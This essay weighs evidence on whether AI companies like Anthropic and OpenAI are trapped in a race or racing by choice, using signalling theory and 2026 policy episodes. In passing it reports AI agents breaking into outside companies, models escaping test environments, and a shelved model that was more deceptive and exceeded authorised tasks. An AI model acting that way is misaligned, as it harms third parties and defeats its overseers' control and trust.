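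Baliga and Sjöström interpret Winston Churchill's 1912 proposal to Germany of a "naval holiday", a year without new warships, as a sincere attempt to avoid a race. Germany refused. They also cite 1935, when Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's, but Hitler was signing treaties he did not intend to keep. A signed treaty that nobody can enforce may not show that a country intends to comply.

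A costly signal is an act that is a much greater burden for someone who does not mean it than for someone who does. CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, described four kinds of costly signals in 2023 and applied them to AI.

| Signal | When the sender pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only on breaking its word | A public commitment to test models |
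| Sunk costs | At once | Building facilities to test AI systems |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Regular checks on how data centres use AI chips |
| Reducible costs | At once, but it can earn the money back | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily |

An expensive act is not necessarily a good signal. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and concludes that sunk costs would do little to reassure them. A country that secretly planned to dominate the others would gain even more from being left alone, so it would accept the same costs. Installment costs have the same weakness. By the same reasoning, an AI company that wants to race could find a large safety team worth the money if the team kept regulators away.

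A company's commitment to pause is good evidence of its intentions only if breaking it would hurt the company. Public promises meet this condition because breaking one damages the company's reputation, but the damage may be small compared with the reward for winning. Patell and Guest think reducible costs are more promising. One of their ideas is for the United States to place assets in escrow with a third party and lose them if it breaks its commitment. A developer could do something similar before a pause. If breaking the pause were worth $5 billion to the company, the deposit would have to be larger than that to deter it.

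Another way to back an offer with a sacrifice is to start carrying it out. Downs and Rocke quote a 1985 proposal by Richard Garwin under which the United States would temporarily put half its nuclear forces out of use. It would send half its submarines to the Antarctic, put half its bombers into storage, and pile 20 metres of earth on top of half its Minuteman silos. The Soviet Union would then have six weeks to follow, and if it did, the cuts would become permanent.

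An AI developer could stop training its next model for six weeks, let inspectors confirm this, and promise to resume only if no major rival joined. Any developer that did this would risk losing six weeks, but one that secretly wanted to race would also risk its rivals joining. It would then have to accept a slowdown it never wanted or publicly break its promise. The offer would therefore be much better evidence that a developer wants a joint slowdown than a statement that it would stop if others did.

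### How far each piece of evidence should move us

A likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. To update a belief, one multiplies the odds by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a company is trapped or self-serving, and leaves the possibility of a mistake aside for now. The company then publicly endorses a joint slowdown. All the probabilities in this example are invented, but suppose that a trapped company would do this 90% of the time and a self-serving one 70% of the time, since it costs little and sounds responsible. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. The probability that the company is trapped rises from 50% to

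0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 56%.

Now suppose that instead of endorsing a slowdown, the company backs a binding rule that would cost it a lot of money. A trapped company might do this only half the time, because it could dislike the details or doubt that the government would enforce them. A self-serving company might do it 5% of the time. The ratio is now 10, and the probability that the company is trapped rises to

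0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 91%.

A company's failure to support a slowdown is also evidence. If the company doesn't back the rule, the probability that it is trapped falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.95), or about 34%. If it won't even endorse a slowdown in public, the probability falls further, to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 25%. Almost any company would give a public endorsement, so giving one can be weak evidence that a company is trapped, while refusing can be stronger evidence that it isn't.

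Adding the mistaken developer changes the picture. Suppose the three explanations start out equally likely, at one third each, and that a mistaken company would back the costly rule 40% of the time. If a company does back it, the probabilities become:

| Explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trapped | 33% | 53% |
| Self-serving | 33% | 5% |
| Mistaken | 33% | 42% |

The company's support for the rule almost rules out the self-serving explanation, but it hardly helps to decide between the other two. A rival's answer to a serious offer might help more. If the rival accepts at once and keeps its word, a company that had insisted the rival would never stop was probably mistaken.

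### What can spoil the tests

Downs and colleagues name four sources of uncertainty in arms races: strategic misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control. All of them affect AI developers too.

Strategic misrepresentation includes supporting a rule for the wrong reason. Suppose a rule would delay the developer sponsoring it by two months and that developer's closest rival by five. The sponsor would slow down but gain three months on its rival, so it might want the rule even if it preferred to race. Sharpe answers the accusation of regulatory capture in *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?* by saying that much of the proposed regulation would apply only to the largest companies. This addresses the worry about start-ups but not the one about rivalry among the large companies.

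Comparing the delays a rule would impose on each company can help show why a developer supports it, especially when the bill changes. If legislators rewrite the rule so that the developer and its rival are both delayed by four months, a developer that wants to slow down but can't do so alone should still support it, while one that wanted an advantage would no longer have that reason to.

A company can also back a law that it expects to fail, which earns it goodwill without restricting what it does. In the invented example, if a self-serving company would back a doomed rule 40% of the time instead of 5%, the company's support would raise the probability that it is trapped from 50% to only 56%, the same as a public endorsement of a slowdown would. The timing of a company's support and the amount it spends help distinguish the two kinds of company. Support that continues as a bill gets close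 to passing is more convincing than a friendly letter about a bill with no chance, and support for a rule that the company then has to obey is the most convincing.

Outsiders have incomplete information about AI companies, so it is hard for them to tell whether a company has slowed down at all. It may delay a release while continuing its research, or refuse inspectors because it really fears that its secrets will leak. CSET acknowledges that openness meant as a signal conflicts with security. Inspectors could promise confidentiality and publish only their conclusions, which would give companies less excuse to refuse. Proving that a company has no hidden models is harder. Patell and Guest think that reassuring a rival country of this might require tracking large amounts of computing power.

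Private statements have a similar problem, because outsiders usually see them only after a leak, a lawsuit or the opening of an archive, and leakers choose which documents to release. Sworn testimony and complete sets of records are better evidence than a single damning email, but they may arrive years too late to affect the decision they explain.

AI companies can misread each other when they haven't agreed what slowing down means. Oye notes that the United States and the Soviet Union had very different ideas of what would violate their agreement on détente, the easing of tension between them in the 1970s. An AI company could count a later release date as restraint, while its rival looked only at how long the company had stopped training. Each might then sincerely accuse the other of cheating. They can prevent much of this by defining a slowdown in advance, for example as a 30-day halt to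 all training runs above a certain size.

Problems of control arise because the people in a company can want different things. Evangelista criticises theories of cooperation that treat a country as a single decision-maker and overlook the domestic pressure to arm. Oye gives the example of weapons suppliers and defence planners, who tend to resist cancelling a weapon even in response to a rival's restraint. Investors who expect fast growth could resist a slowdown at an AI company in the same way, and founders may want something different from both their investors and their staff. A chief executive might sincerely want to match a rival's slowdown but be unable to do so.

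We should attribute evidence of what a company wants to the people who produced it. For example, a decision to delay a model is evidence about the people who had the power to approve the delay and those who could have overruled it. When these groups disagree, the company may have no single position. It is then more useful to find out who would decide whether to accept a joint slowdown if one were offered.

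What a developer wants can also change. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, growing danger can turn a deadlock into a trap, so a company that opposed a slowdown in 2023 and supports one in 2026 may have been honest both times. But the same switch would also suit a company that had just taken the lead. Patell and Guest describe a related problem they call type shift, in which new people may take charge or the prospect of great power may change the people already there. An honest signal of restraint today therefore doesn't guarantee restraint later.

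One partial remedy is to date every piece of evidence and give more weight to recent conduct. Another is to ask developers to say beforehand how much danger would make them support a joint slowdown. Sharpe similarly suggests that the world agree now on which warning signs would justify a coordinated pause. A company that names a warning sign and acts when it appears has shown that its change of position was not just convenient. If it keeps raising the threshold as the danger approaches, that is evidence that it chooses its positions for convenience.

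The arithmetic can also go wrong if several pieces of evidence have the same origin. Suppose a company endorses a slowdown in an essay, an interview, a speech, a blog post and a letter to Congress. Multiplying the odds by 0.9/0.7 five times would raise the probability that it is trapped from 50% to 78%. But if all five followed from one decision about what to say in public, the last four add almost nothing, and the probability should stay close to 56%. Before counting a new piece of evidence, one should ask how surprising it would be from a self-serving company that had already produced the earlier ones. It would be no surprise if such a company gave a second speech, but it would be surprising if it made a large sacrifice to carry out the first.

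## What companies tell different audiences and put in writing

A company gives up little by making a speech in favour of slowing down. But outsiders can compare its speeches with its safety policies, its regulatory filings and what it tells investors when raising money. They can check whether the company gives the public, investors and governments the same account of the race, and whether it has made any written commitment that would cost it money or embarrass it if it changed course.

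### Clauses about rivals

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence (AGI, which it defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work) could become a race without time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

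The promise was never as firm as it sounds, because OpenAI kept the right to decide which rivals were careful enough to deserve its help. It also required little sacrifice in 2018, when AGI seemed far away and OpenAI had no commercial product. Keeping it would have required a great deal more by April 2026, when Altman (2026) left it out of *Our principles*. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside, although the Charter was still on the company's website in June with the clause intact. In *Our principles*, Altman promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but gives no reason for the omission. The closest replacement is his expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work", but he doesn't say what would start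 or end such a period.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company described an exception. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its standards, but that limit drops whenever the least careful rival weakens its safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause at the time. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI wrote that the framework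 "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

Anthropic called its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The original 2023 version committed the company to pause if it could not have the safeguards ready in time, according to GovAI. Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. One executive explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", in an interview quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

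People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, points out that earlier versions of the policy had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A commenter on the post quoted an earlier essay about such policies, which said that "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development", and thought it would be odd if this silently meant "unless others don't delay". Both have a point, because Anthropic had put this exception in writing, but an ordinary reader would not have expected the company to use it.

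Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The policy reached version 3.4 on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed that version as current on 2 December. An appendix contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them, set out in the table below, can require a delay. Under the other, if a competitor adopts a clearly better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

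| Clause | What sets it off | Who judges | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | A careful rival is close to AGI | OpenAI | Stops competing and helps |
| OpenAI framework, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | May relax its own requirements |
| Anthropic policy, 2026: in the lead | Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Anthropic | Delays until it can make a strong safety case or has lost its lead |
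| Anthropic policy, 2026: careful rivals | All competitors with such models can strongly argue that they have contained the risk | Anthropic | Matches or exceeds their safety, delaying if needed |

Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, writing that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

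### Telling a way out from a pretext

A clause such as "we may adjust our requirements" hardly helps to show whether a developer is unable to slow down or is making excuses, because it would suit the developer in either case. A developer that can't slow down needs a way out of its promises, since keeping safeguards that its rivals lack could make it fall behind and achieve little. One that is making excuses wants to be able to drop a safeguard when it becomes inconvenient. The clause's wording can be more informative, because vague conditions are much more useful to a company looking for a pretext.

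Anthropic writes in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A credible exception needs the same three things. OpenAI's 2025 clause has a trigger, but OpenAI itself decides whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable" and doesn't promise to restore its requirements if the rival improves.

A better clause might let the company relax a safeguard requirement for 90 days if a named outside evaluator confirms that a rival has released a model above a stated level of danger without matching safeguards. The company would then have to restore the requirement unless the evaluator confirmed that the rival still lacked those safeguards. A developer that is really unable to slow down would give up very little by signing this, since it only wants to use the exception when the threat is real, while a self-serving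 developer would lose the freedom to decide for itself when a rival was bad enough. A company could go further and give an outsider the right to sue if it weakened its policy within, say, five years.

Anthropic makes it harder for itself to use its rivals as an excuse. It must meet extra reporting requirements if it finds that the industry's systems pose a high risk and partly justifies going ahead by citing the danger of other companies' models. In its regular risk report, it must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how much weight it gave the comparison, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors. Normally, only the chief executive and one other official need to approve it.

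This is a real obstacle, though everyone who has to approve the report is part of Anthropic's own governance. The policy requires outside review when the Trust asks for it, or when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Outside reviewers can publish their criticisms, unless the Trust asked for a private review, but they can't stop the model.

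### The June essay and its critics

In *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, Anthropic discussed recursive self-improvement and argued that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, so that society and safety research could keep up. A meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic called this verification much harder than checking compliance with a missile treaty, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. If such verification were possible, Anthropic expected that it would join the other leading developers in slowing down or pausing.

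The full headline of Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026) wrongly said that Anthropic had urged "a global pause on development". ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* attacked the essay for not calling for one. ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of deliberately showing concern to worried audiences and optimism to investors "while making no concrete commitments". As an example, it quoted Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and co-author of the essay. When CNN asked whether Anthropic wanted the industry to slow or pause, Clark began by saying that the company had built amazingly powerful technology and "We're going to keep building it."

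That quotation is accurate but leaves out the rest of the answer. Clark then compared AI development to a car with a gas pedal and no brake, and said that people might one day want the option to stop accelerating. That is also the essay's position, so in this case a television audience and Anthropic's readers heard the same thing. Someone can honestly want the option to pause while opposing a pause today, for example if they expect AI to go well with sensible precautions and consider that option one of them.

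ControlAI also overstates its case by treating old and new statements as messages to different audiences. It notes that two years earlier Amodei had called pausing AI the "most extreme" version of an extreme position. But Amodei may have changed his position as AI advanced, and he has explained the change in public. A better test is to compare what a company tells different audiences in the same month.

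ControlAI is right on the central point. Anthropic promised in the essay to research verification, hold conversations with policymakers, researchers and rivals, and publish the results. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that Anthropic also planned to approach lawmakers. A company with no intention of slowing down could easily do all of this. Anthropic's statement about pausing commits it to nothing until somebody builds a verification system that does not exist, and even then Anthropic only "expects" that it would take part. Anthropic later set itself a deadline of January 15, 2027 for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, which is part of its October roadmap, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). But Anthropic describes such roadmap goals as public targets, not hard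 commitments.

OpenAI left more of the decision to others. OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda on 3 June, the day before Anthropic's essay. The agenda starts from the five principles in Altman's April document, in which he writes that key decisions about AI should be "made via democratic processes" and not just by AI labs. In a post the following week, Altman and Pachocki called for international coordination that would let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed" (quoted by ControlAI). They also restated their plan to build an automated AI researcher.

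A government would be a more independent judge of when to slow down than any company. But OpenAI's appeal to governments leaves open what it would do in the meantime and whether it would support a government's decision to slow down. Anthropic at least described the circumstances in which it expected to slow down, so critics can compare its conduct with that description.

### What investors heard

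ControlAI claims that the companies have consistently pitched recursive self-improvement to investors as the way to a decisive advantage. An older pitch to investors, reported by TechCrunch in April 2023, partly supports this. In it, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. A company that believed this had a strong reason to race, but also a reason to prefer winning to a joint slowdown. The prediction has not come true. Amodei now says that American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

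Anthropic's filings for its sale of shares provide more recent evidence. They deserve more weight than interviews because investors can sue over false statements in them. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two versions of one statement. Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. In an amendment on 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what its current models had shown.

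The threshold is high. Among other conditions, Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two used to. In the policy's example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each tripled in a normal year, their combined effect would grow 9 times (3 × 3). At double the rate, it would grow 81 times (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not by itself meet the threshold.

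A day before the amendment, Anthropic published a safety document for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The company judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner sees no contradiction, because one judgment is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Still, the more dramatic claim appears in the document for investors, who can read a warning that AI is speeding up its own development as a promise of growth. Anthropic therefore passes the test of telling everyone roughly the same thing, but that test is easy to pass when one statement can both alarm the public and attract investors.

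In his principles, Altman acknowledges that it can look strange for OpenAI to buy huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small. He explains that the company does so out of a "fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity". He does not say that competition forces OpenAI to spend the money. The statement may leave out motives that sound less noble, but taken at face value it describes a company that would want to expand quickly even without rivals.

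Anthropic's announcement to investors also bears on its safety policy, which requires the company to delay if it has or will soon have a highly capable model (one that crosses the same threshold) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. The November filing suggests that Anthropic could soon meet the first condition, but it is unlikely to meet the second because rivals are only a few months behind. The policy's commitment to match careful rivals requires strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk, and nobody has that evidence now.

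This leaves out the situation Anthropic considers likely, in which its rivals are close behind and some of them are careless. The policy doesn't require any delay then, although Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing even when no commitment applies. So Anthropic has committed to slowing down mainly when competition is weak or its rivals are being careful too. A trapped company could safely make that commitment, but it is also the one a self-serving company would lose least by making. Anthropic's actions beyond the policy are therefore more informative. For example, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November.

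### Evaluators inside the companies

Some commitments that followed the summer's statements are harder to fake. In September, Anthropic promised to let in embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access, and in November Amodei wrote that it had begun working with them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the terms. Six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, have this access, and Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

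OpenAI followed in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. It is harder for OpenAI to win over or wear down four organisations than one. But a narrow scope can keep an evaluator away from the most worrying model, and a delay gives OpenAI time to benefit from something its rivals don't know about.

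How much these arrangements would cost an insincere company depends on what the evaluators can find and tell the world. Suppose a company would gain *G* by secretly breaking a safety promise, and would lose *L* in customers, staff and political trust if the public found out. If evaluators have a probability *q* of discovering the breach and a probability *s* of publishing it in a form that readers can understand, breaking the promise doesn't pay when

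*q* × *s* × *L* > *G*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that *G* is $1 billion and *L* is $5 billion. Evaluators who see nearly everything and publish freely might have a *q* of 0.6 and an *s* of 0.9. The expected loss would then be $2.7 billion, which exceeds *G* and would deter the company from cheating. If a narrow scope and heavy redactions reduced both *q* and *s* to 0.4, the expected loss would be $0.8 billion, which is less than *G*, so cheating would pay. On the published terms, METR's place at Anthropic looks like the costlier signal, though much depends on how the two companies use their powers to redact.

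Evaluators can expose a broken promise only if the company has made one. A company that never promised to go slower has no reason to hide from them that it is training its next model as fast as possible. Accepting evaluators is therefore better evidence that a company means its safety promises than that it would like to slow down. It also counts somewhat against the view that talk of safety is only for show, because a company that wanted to conceal its conduct would take a considerable risk by accepting them.

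### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Amodei writes that the Accord encourages steps similar to embedded evaluation across the industry. In December the government set deadlines. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

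Signing required little change from Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had safety teams and were letting in outside evaluators. A company that has done less would have to change more, though it could hire a friendly auditor and give its safety team little power. Neither deadline limits how fast anyone may train a model, so a company that wanted to race could meet both. It would have good reason to, since refusing would annoy the White House and attract suspicion. We would therefore learn more from a company missing a deadline that the others met than from a company meeting it.

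The auditors could still affect the pace of development, because several companies make their caution depend on what their rivals do. Anthropic has promised that if it has strong evidence that every competitor with highly capable models can contain the risk, it will match their safety, delaying its own models if necessary. Competent auditors with access to those models could provide that evidence, or show which company was preventing the promise from taking effect.

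## What happened when developers held back

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause alone, but six weeks later it still held back a powerful new model. OpenAI held back twice in the following months, and in June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it wanted to sell. Each of these episodes tests the prediction that a developer who slows down alone will suffer heavily for it, which is the basis for the claim that developers are unable to slow down.

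The effect of holding back depends heavily on what a developer holds back. If it withholds a release, it loses the money customers would have paid for the model, but this does not by itself slow development, because the company can keep using the finished model privately. If it restricts internal use, its own researchers can't use the model to build the next one. If it delays training, it gets the next model later.

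Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, puts the average interval between new models at about four months. Suppose a company finishes models at that rate, in months 4, 8 and 12, but holds each one for two months before releasing it. The public gets them in months 6, 10 and 14. The company looks slower to outsiders, but its research continues at the same pace. It may even gain on its rivals, because they can't copy a model until they can use it.

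| Case in 2026 | What the developer held back | For how long | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | General release | About nine weeks, until the public had a newer model | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's two newest models, June | Access to models already on sale | 19 days | US Commerce Department |
| OpenAI after its agents' break-ins, July | Part of its training | Unclear | OpenAI |
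| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Release | For good, with a successor two to seven weeks after the planned date | OpenAI |

### Claude Mythos

On 7 April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had learned on its own to find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. Some of the flaws had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios. Goldstein says the model could find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities. Anthropic kept it from the general public, and by 10 June people could use Claude Fable 5, a newer model with unusually strict safeguards.

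There is little sign that withholding Mythos did Anthropic lasting damage, as its revenue kept growing very quickly. Revenue might have grown faster with Mythos on sale, but if no rival had anything comparable, customers who wanted it could not buy a better model elsewhere, and Anthropic could sell them Fable in June. Publicly calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good advertising for its developer.

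Anthropic's researchers were already working with Mythos Preview when the company polled them about it in March, before the public had heard about the model's abilities. So the people building its successors had the model while Anthropic was withholding it from ordinary customers. Withholding the model may well have prevented a wave of hacking, as intended, but it is no evidence that Anthropic could develop AI more slowly.

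Mythos affected rivals mainly through the US government's response. According to Axios, the news about Mythos pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, as Lawfare reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The government was probably reacting more to what Anthropic said Mythos could do than to its decision to withhold the model. Still, a company that holds back can't assume its rivals will remain entirely free, because governments may react too.

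### Nineteen days in June

Late on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The department cited national security concerns but, Goldstein notes, did not define them. Lawfare describes the result as a forced withdrawal of both models, which lasted until 1 July.

This is the most useful of the four cases for measuring what a developer loses by holding back, because Anthropic didn't choose it. A company that decides when to hold back can pick a moment when it has little to lose. The Commerce Department had no reason to pick such a moment, and it acted just after Fable 5 had reached the public.

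A rough upper limit on the immediate loss is easy to work out. At the rate Kahn reported for August, $65 billion a year, 19 days of revenue comes to

$65 billion × 19/365 ≈ $3.4 billion.

Anthropic would have lost that much only if it had sold nothing, but its older models were still available, so the true figure must be much smaller. The company also did not lose enough customers to stop growing, and in November it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

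This is limited evidence. Nineteen days is a short time for a large business to move its software to another supplier, especially if it expects the dispute to end soon. Customers could also see that the government was to blame. If Anthropic had withdrawn the models voluntarily, some customers might have wondered how often it would do so again. And the order concerned who could use finished models, so the episode shows little about what a developer would lose by slowing down training.

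### OpenAI stops twice

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios. Axios later described the pause as covering parts of frontier development. This is the only one of the four cases in which a developer is known to have stopped training.

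The pause can't have delayed OpenAI's work for long. On 3 September, 44 days after the disclosure, the company released GPT-6 Astra, with major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. Five days later it revealed that a stronger, still unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. That week Pachocki wrote, in a post quoted by Axios, that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", which implies that the industry had not yet slowed down.

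Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, recalls that models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also escaped their test environments over the summer. But Anthropic did not announce its own training delay until November. OpenAI's pause therefore doesn't seem to have prompted a series of pauses or let a rival take a large lead.

It's also doubtful whether the pause counts as restraint. OpenAI needed to find out how its agents had hacked two outside parties, and it may have paused because a second break-in could easily have cost more than leaving some computers idle.

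OpenAI's decision in September was more deliberate. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

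By 19 November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the new models. In the meantime, Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Astra matched Fable on the ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks, and was three points behind on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI had therefore skipped a release and come back roughly level. After trying Astra, however, Mowshowitz judged it intelligent but a step back in many forms of usefulness (*AI #197*, 2026). That could result from caution, hurry or neither.

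### OpenAI's flat revenue

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune relayed in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Those two months cover almost exactly the period when GPT-6.1 Astra should have been on sale, so someone who thinks restraint is ruinous could cite the reported figures as evidence.

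Suppose the whole standstill was due to the missing model, and that annualized revenue would otherwise have climbed steadily to $60 billion. It would then have averaged $55 billion over the two months instead of $50 billion, so OpenAI would have lost

$5 billion × 2/12 ≈ $0.8 billion,

or about a tenth of what it took in during that time. The larger danger is that the gap persists. A company that stays $10 billion a year below where it would have been loses another $0.8 billion or so every month, and a short delay can then become expensive long after it has ended.

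But there are several other possible causes. Customers may have preferred Anthropic's models, or lost confidence in OpenAI after the break-ins. If Mowshowitz is right about GPT-6.2 Astra, the new model may not have helped much when it finally came out. And GPT-6.1 Astra might have sold badly or seriously harmed a customer, in which case shelving it saved OpenAI money.

Anthropic's experience doesn't fit the idea that holding back explains revenue. It withheld Mythos, lost two models for 19 days, and still grew much faster than it could reasonably have expected. Two companies are far too few to establish how restraint affects sales, but they do suggest that the effect of delays this long is small enough for other factors to hide it.

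### What Anthropic did in November

Amodei's second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, is unusual in listing several kinds of restraint at once. Parekh notes that Amodei presents the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

| Step | What it limits | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| No general release of new frontier models | Release | Until Anthropic improves the classifiers that detect misuse |
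| Limited use of one frontier model by staff | Internal use | While Anthropic tested it and strengthened its monitoring |
| No use of a new frontier model for research into more capable models | Internal use | The first 14 days after training |
| Later pretraining of the next model | Training | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Technical staff move to safety and security | Research effort | Indefinitely for dozens, with over 100 more on the way |

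*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei delays pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for a model that does not exist yet. Some news reports confused this with a delayed release. Johnson, for instance, describes the six weeks as a pause in releasing Anthropic's latest model. Customers can still use the current models, as Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

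The delay may not have been real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspects that Anthropic may have finished pretraining one generation and moved its computers to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replies that somebody at the company would blow the whistle on a fake delay. The embedded evaluators could settle the matter if their terms allow them to publish an answer. Until someone settles it, the delay deserves less weight than a stoppage that outsiders have confirmed.

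Even a real delay might not slow AI by much. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models the effect of postponing Anthropic's pretraining run by six weeks. His median estimate is that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, about 6% of the six weeks, though he thinks the model understates the delay a little. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better training methods while the run is on hold.

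By Lifland's estimates, the 14-day wait would have a larger effect, though it sounds more modest. If Anthropic kept it up as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These figures are medians of wide distributions. The wait would apply to each new frontier model, withholding a tool that speeds up all the other work, but Anthropic hasn't promised to keep it for any particular number of models. Safety and security researchers can use the model during the wait, which gives them a small head start on their colleagues.

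Lifland's estimate implies that the six-week delay reduces Anthropic's lead by much less than Amodei suggests. If Lifland is right, the claim that developers can't slow down is weaker, because Anthropic can postpone its biggest project and hardly fall behind. But the delay also gives the world very little extra time, so its main value would lie in what Anthropic does with the six weeks, such as making the model's weights harder to steal.

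Moving people may turn out to be the step that sets Anthropic back the most. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that more than 100 employees, including several of the most senior, are leaving the teams that build the company's models. Computers left idle in November can still train a model in January, but a research leader who spends a year on security loses that year of capability research. Outsiders can't yet tell how much the moves have slowed development.

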